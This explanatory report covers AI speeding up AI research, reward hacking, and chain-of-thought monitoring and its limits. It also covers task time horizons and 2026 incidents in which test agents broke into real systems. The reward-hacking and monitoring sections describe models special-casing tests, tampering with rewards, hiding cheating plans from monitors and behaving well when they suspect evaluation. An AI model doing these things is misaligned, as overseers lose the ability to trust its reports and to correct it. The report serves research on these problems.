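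The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, so Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement as the company defines it.

The 26% figure covers far more kinds of work than the share of merged code does, but it relies on Claude to grade itself. Written records may also miss decisions that people made in conversation. The rise is steep partly because the grades are levels. If many tasks were already just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all into that level at once. The figure also doesn't measure how much time the company saved.

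### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as a system that could set its own research questions.

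By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so agents ran for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The total includes subagents, and many agents can run at once. Before June, total agent runtime was lower than the hours people worked.

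Kahn presents the figure as more than three days of research output per human workday, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran. If four agents each spend two hours on the same fix and three of them fail, they add a full agent-workday to the total and produce one fix. An agent might also do in ten minutes what takes a person all day. The figure is also an average, and use varies widely between people. The median user's agent use in the research organisation came to over $600 a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the 90th-percentile user's came to over $7,000.

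OpenAI used a model to classify whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so the "intern" usually needed supervision on work much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. The intervention figure excludes sessions with unclear outcomes and doesn't distinguish a quick correction from a complete change of approach.

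High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens that agents wrote. Token counts are a poor measure of how much planning agents do, since a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of tokens. But OpenAI also says directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Some other signs relate more directly to research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown. Researchers asked fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding its regular help sessions. Agents had evidently removed some of the small delays that hold up experiments.

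### Why faster coding speeds up research less

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 days of that work tenfold. Those 80 days become 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

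| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Before long, getting AI to do more kinds of work matters more than speeding up the work it already does. In the example, the part AI doesn't speed up grows from 20% of the project to 71%. OpenAI likewise expects its hardest-to-automate research tasks to take up more of people's effort. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

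The 80% in this calculation is a share of time, so it isn't interchangeable with Anthropic's 80%, which is a share of merged code. If an experiment needs two days of coding, five days of training on expensive chips and one day of analysis, making the coding ten times faster cuts the total from 8 days to 6.2, a speedup of only 1.3 times. The researcher could prepare other experiments during the training, but those would need chips too. John Schulman similarly said on Patel's podcast that a researcher does not become 100 times more productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person.

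People do more of the work that AI makes easier, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks. For example, Anthropic's engineers had Claude make more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work adds value that a calculation based on the old tasks would omit, though probably less per hour than the work people had prioritized.

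Estimates vary widely of how much more productive researchers would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than the one it had observed, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post interprets this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times faster, and gives its own estimate of 5 times. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests about 8 times.

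A simple formula makes these estimates comparable. If computing resources stay the same and the pace of progress is proportional to Lᵃ, where L is how many times faster researchers work, each estimate implies a value of a. That value then gives the effect of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported:

| Source of the estimate | Speedup of labour needed to double progress | Pace of progress if labour is 4 times faster |
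|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's author | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood's author reads it | 40 times | 1.3 times |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders rarely get to check such estimates against a company's own data. In October 2026, Perrigo's TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) covered a report on how AI companies are working toward self-improving AI and called it a rare look at the subject. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later, and METR's staff had worked inside the company for it.

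According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR estimates that Claude's scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until that month (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

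The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible explanation, according to METR, is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real. The choice of index also matters because Anthropic's and Epoch's versions disagree about the newest models. Both indices consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

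METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, so AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. Progress would then have been about 1.6 times as fast as without AI. This is within the range of the conversions above, but those started from a survey of employees in March, and models have improved since.

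Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as close to the industry and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, which gave the company a financial interest in appearing to accelerate. It also calls the assessment "commissioned", but METR says that it took no payment, only free use of Claude. The redactions are the more serious problem, because readers have to rely on METR's judgement that AI caused the faster progress.

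The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold that applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July but agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 are both available, so it is hard to determine whether progress has reached the threshold of exactly 2.

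### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A one-time gain in research speed would make each future model arrive earlier. For development to keep accelerating, each new model must increase the speed of research by a larger factor than the amount of research needed for the next model grows. Suppose the current model took 12 months to develop and doubles the speed of research. If its successor needs 1.5 times as much research, it will take 9 months, and at the same ratios the model after that will take less than 7. If the successor needs three times as much research, it will take 18 months, so development slows down even though each model makes researchers faster.

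Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's observation is relevant to the next year, but the trend since October 2025 is only about a year long. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025, so the first months may be a poor guide to how strongly AI's contribution compounds. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is also inconclusive, because a backlog of human research could explain it.

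Compute is the most concrete limit, because AI agents need chips both to run and to test their ideas. This is a problem for the common argument, which Charlie O'Neill described on Patel's podcast, that once an AI agent is even slightly better than every human researcher, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies and overcome any other bottleneck. If the company had a hundred times more ideas but could test only twice as many, most of the new ideas would go untested. Better algorithms and smaller experiments can get more research out of the same chips, and METR's finding that compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration suggests that this limit has not yet stopped progress from speeding up.

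People disagree more about research judgement, meaning the ability to choose good problems and recognise which results to trust. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does much of that work. The test with 129 moments tentatively suggests that judgement might also improve with training, like any other skill. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test in which six models did real professional tasks from Epoch's own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch analyses AI and does not build frontier models, so the result is only indirect evidence about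 research at Anthropic.

Human review also slows research, but companies can decide how much review to keep. They could let agents merge code and start experiments without approval, at the risk of missing errors or misbehaviour. Kaplan writes that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on companies' confidence in their monitoring. The speed of automated research will therefore depend partly on how much unreviewed work companies or their regulators accept.

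## Exploited rewards and the monitoring of reasoning

When people review less of an AI system's work, they rely more on its training and on automatic checks. In both, a model can earn a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

### How a score separates from its purpose

Suppose a coding model has to write a function that converts dates from one calendar to another. The verifier tests the function on three dates, and the model can read the test file. Instead of working out the conversion rules, the model could special-case the tests by writing a function that recognises those three dates and returns stored answers. This function would earn the full reward without solving the problem, as did the median function that stored its five expected answers.

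RL reinforces whichever of these the model already tends to do. Say that 2% of its attempts solve the task properly, 6% special-case the tests and 92% fail, so the average reward is 0.08. In a simplified model with only these three options, the policy gradient changes the preference for each option by its probability times its advantage:

proper solution: 0.02 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.018
special-casing: 0.06 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.055
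failure: 0.92 × (0 − 0.08) = −0.074

Special-casing and solving the task earn the same reward, but the model tries special-casing three times as often, so its preference for special-casing grows three times as fast.

More training makes the model more likely to find rare exploits. If one attempt in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the verifier, a run of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of including such an attempt. A run of 5.3 million attempts, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, would include about 53 even if the exploit stayed equally rare, but each success makes it more common.

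Longer tasks also favour exploits, because each added step gives honest work another chance to fail but may not make a shortcut any harder. Suppose an agent cheats successfully on 5% of attempts, whatever the length of the task, and works honestly on the rest, with a 99% chance of getting each step right. If honest attempts are rewarded only when every step is right, cheating accounts for 5.5% of the rewarded attempts on a 10-step task, 13% on a 100-step task and 89% on a 500-step task. Agents on long tasks also have more files and tools they can use to influence their score.

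A model can exploit a reward without giving a false answer. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model kept timing the same code, trying to get a fast reading. The model wrote "same code, lucky measurement" in its own notes.

Reward models also have flaws. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins.

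### How often models cheat

The rates of cheating in the table below range from about 80% to less than 0.1%, largely because evaluators count different things. Rogero collected the figures from METR, Cursor and the AI research organisation Transluce. The other figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Some of the tests cover related misconduct as well as reward hacking.

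| Evaluator | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Attempts to reward hack on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test | Claude Opus 4.6: about 80% |
| Cursor | Successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro for which the model had looked up a known solution | Claude Opus 4.8: 63% |
| OpenAI | Attempts to work around an access error or policy warning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64%; GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| OpenAI | Attacks on an off-limits system during extremely hard security tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
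| peralice | Use of improper shortcuts, averaged over an unfinished benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30%; Claude Fable 5.2: about 10% |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions with severe false claims of success or weakening of oversight | Nearly 2% |
| OpenAI | Simulated internal coding tasks with conduct a reasonable user would strongly object to | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135%; GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |

OpenAI put warnings and off-limits systems in its tests to see whether models would break rules, but misconduct rates are also high on MirrorCode and SWE-bench Pro, which test coding ability. The lowest rates come from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 ordinary tasks. Less serious misconduct was much more common than serious misconduct in that simulation, and the monitor flagged it in 19% of tasks for Sol and 14% for Astra.

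The rate of cheating also depends on whether it is measured across all attempts or only successes. If a model makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 40 and looks up the answer in 25 of those, it has cheated in 25% of its attempts but 63% of its successes. Cursor's figure is a share of successes. It doesn't show how many of those bugs Opus 4.8 could have fixed unaided, but it does show that the benchmark score is a poor measure of the model's ability to fix bugs. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model tested in the same setup. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

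Asking a model not to cheat has had little effect. In a 2025 METR test, the model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods the designer probably intended.

It's unclear whether more capable models cheat more. In one study Rogero cites, they generally did, except for GPT models. In another, they did, except for Claude models, and in a third, they cheated less. These results may conflict because a more capable model can find more exploits but can also solve more tasks honestly. One of the benchmarks found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, so a model's cheating rate also depends on how hard the test is.

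Graders can also miss cheating. When peralice first read attempts by Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Models that special-case tests are a nuisance to programmers, but researchers worry more that such models might learn a general habit of pursuing rewards by any means. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They looked for other misconduct in a model that had learned to reward hack in the kind of RL Anthropic uses for its products. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased the rates of deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research.

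RL from human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

A method called inoculation prompting worked better. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explain it with an example much like the calendar function. During training, they add an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the prompt, then leave it out when the model is in use. The model still special-cases the tests during training, but it is now following instructions. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to cheat when asked rather than when cheating is rewarded, though Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works.

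The explanation also suggests a limit, since a model that has learned to cheat under certain conditions may cheat again when a prompt resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broader misconduct, which then appears only under such conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended inoculation as one of several defences. Developers can also remove the cause by repairing the environments so that cheating earns no reward, but they have to find the flaws before the model learns to exploit them.

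Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used RL to train a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this setup a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

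However, the model appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader or offered no high reward for misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no sabotage of research, no attempts at self-preservation and no pursuit of reward beyond the current task. The misconduct was severe but narrower than in the 2025 study, and it seems to have been a means to a higher score. This makes it harder to find, and Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal it.

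They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to the security incidents of 2026. The comparison with the earlier version supports this, but the trained model had also received much more RL. Training another model for just as long in repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training.

Another experiment found a similar tendency in o3, a model OpenAI had released. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward, then made the two conflict. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as its training progressed.

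### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models often write out their plans, including plans to cheat. One OpenAI model wrote during training, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model check such reasoning for reward hacking (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This could be far more effective than examining only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini, which matters because developers may not have a trusted monitor as capable as their newest model.

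Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains why this should work. If training rewards only the outcome and nobody grades the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. Suppose a developer did use the monitor in training and subtracted a penalty λ whenever the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat:

reward = test result − λ × (1 if the monitor objects, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.5, a model that writes down a plan to cheat and then cheats gets a reward of 0.5. If it cheats without writing down the plan, it gets 1. An honest attempt that fails gets 0. Training would therefore favour silent cheating, and a larger penalty wouldn't help, because it applies only when the plan is written down. Baker and colleagues observed that models trained against a monitor could learn to conceal their reasoning and go on cheating.

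Leaving the reasoning ungraded also has drawbacks. A developer who reads a plan to cheat can't train the model not to write such plans. The safer response is to fix the faulty test, which takes more work. The developer also gives up a way to make the reasoning more readable. DeepSeek made the opposite choice when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable, so users can't check the reasoning themselves.

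Chain-of-thought monitoring has never caught everything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls it promising but imperfect. In one reward hacking benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of cases included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, so a monitor looking only for such statements would miss the other 28%. Even an explicit rationale may not sound suspicious, because models often describe an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

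### Why monitoring is becoming less reliable

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was progressively diminishing. He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between what they grade and what they leave alone.
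- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra support the last two. When OpenAI turned off Astra's reasoning, it could still do far more than earlier models in the same condition. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of tasks Astra can complete without reasoning may have grown about tenfold. The better base models of 2026 are therefore harder to monitor, since a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning leaves a monitor with only its actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, including that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning.

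Models' control over their own reasoning has also increased quickly. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI published an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Its test gives a model an ordinary question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Although writing in lowercase is harmless, the ability to control the reasoning makes it less trustworthy as a record of how the model reached its answer.

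Monitorability, or how much a monitor can learn from what it reads, requires a different test. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three kinds. Researchers can slip a hint into a question and see whether the monitor notices that it changed the answer. They can check whether the monitor identifies the steps a model used, or whether it predicts a property of the result, such as an attempt to reward hack. The score combines two rates:

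g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases of misbehavior and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the harmless cases.

By this measure, monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also generally did worse with Astra, but monitors that saw only actions did better. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap largely closed in several tests when Astra wrote as much as Sol, but it remained in two. In one of those two, an added opinion swayed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently.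 OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape detection when researchers instructed it to.

These results weaken but don't refute the argument for leaving reasoning ungraded. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during RL. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Leaving reasoning ungraded removes one incentive to conceal, but it doesn't keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some unspecified limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

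The trend may extend beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its extended thinking. Anthropic takes this and other test results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity and so would not depend on what it writes.

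### Training better conduct by RL

RL can reinforce honesty as well as cheating if the reward favours it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested whether good conduct also spreads beyond the training tasks. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They trained one model with a small amount of this material in an otherwise ordinary RL run, and a second from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute but none of the material.

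The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. If each result were an independent coin toss, the chance of a count that high would be less than one in a million. The evaluations overlap, so the true probability is higher, and the count doesn't measure the size of the gains. The gains extended well beyond the training topics. A model trained on good conduct only in health conversations improved on tests of reward hacking and deception in other areas, and a model trained without health or science examples improved on health.

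The trained model also resisted prompts that encouraged harmful behaviour, and it held up better when Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the comparison model in that test had received no RL, and ordinary RL might have provided some of the same protection.

Training on good examples before RL has been less dependable. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Training on documents about well-behaved AI didn't substantially improve results in realistic tests. If RL can erase what a model learned earlier, developers have a strong reason to reward good conduct during RL. Pachocki considers rewarding good conduct this way very effective in the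 average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers.

OpenAI made changes throughout Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading in RL, and the rates in the table fell sharply, though how much RL alone contributed is unknown. In the simulation of ordinary tasks, serious flags fell from 73 to 34. But OpenAI identified misconduct there by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning tends to reveal less than Sol's, so the monitor could have missed some misconduct, which would account for part of the decline. The fall from 55% to 0% in attacks on an off-limits system is harder to explain this way, because that rate is based on the model's actions.

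Even that result didn't fully carry over to other tests. In difficult security exercises simulated by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets or took similar malicious actions in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment go beyond its evidence, and that some apparent improvements may be warning signs.

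Models may also behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence either way. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this changed the model's behaviour.

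peralice made such an estimate for one environment by adding a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that a low cheating rate in a recognisable test can understate what the same model does when it believes the task is real.

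## What longer autonomous work has led to

When an agent works alone for longer, more of its actions go unread. METR uses a measure called the time horizon to track how much work models can do. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model finishes with 50% success.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this worked until the autumn of 2026. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

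P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it has a one-half chance of success), and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model has a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a three-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

The best models of early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes. Later estimates rose quickly:

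| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

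Epoch AI finds that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to spread. Part of this speed-up may come from measuring ability by task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range around 2024, so their horizons could grow quickly without an equally large gain in ability, but this doesn't explain the growth from two hours to twelve.

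### Models that outgrew the test

METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it had few very long ones. It had also estimated, rather than measured, how long many of the longest tasks take humans. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a workday to more than a workweek.

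Choices in the analysis also mattered more as fewer tasks remained difficult for the models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

On 20 November, METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also say in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with less than fourfold at the pace of 2019 to 2025.

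The models did worse when success required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results would be expected if RL works best where a program can check the answer, but two kinds of task are too few to show that RL is the reason.

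### What a 50% horizon means at work

A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long job also doesn't count as a long task if it splits into independent parts. For example, METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

An employer would usually want a success rate well above 50%. On the curve above, with k = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take about 7 minutes. The 7-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR has too few short tasks to measure 99% reliability. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, but they start out much shorter.

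A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in which group could rely on the model for the first and avoid paying for repeated attempts at the second.

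METR's human times come from people who have never seen the project. An experienced employee might need one hour for a task that takes a new contractor four, so a model with a four-hour horizon may save that employee only an hour. Real work also involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no model in METR's original study passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks. That figure is out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before, but the difference between clean and messy work persists in the November results.

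### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

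Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

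Another hacking incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pachocki writes that the agents had learned not to manipulate people and did not try to, but that they took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of values they had been taught in other settings. METR carried out a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

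### How far RL explains the incidents

The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, and the false instruction partly explains why it attacked them. Neither explains why the models carried on after seeing evidence that the targets were real. RL could have encouraged this. If an environment rewards a model only for breaking into a target, the model gets no reward for stopping to ask whether the target is real.

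Pachocki suggests that a model may start RL with good values from earlier training, but that enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to rationalize the actions it needs to achieve them. He thinks this likely happened in recent incidents with another company's model, which he does not name. For OpenAI's own agents, he points instead to a gap in their training.

Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This evidence is more direct, but Anthropic has published little of it in detail. The experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the link to flawed environments, since a model began to attack outside systems in simulations after training in exploitable ones.

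RL is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but nobody has shown how much it mattered. A company could find out more by recreating the incidents in a closed network and comparing how versions of the model from before and after RL behave. It would also have to account for differences in skill, since an earlier version might leave outside systems alone only because it couldn't break into them.

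### OpenAI's pause and where the compute went

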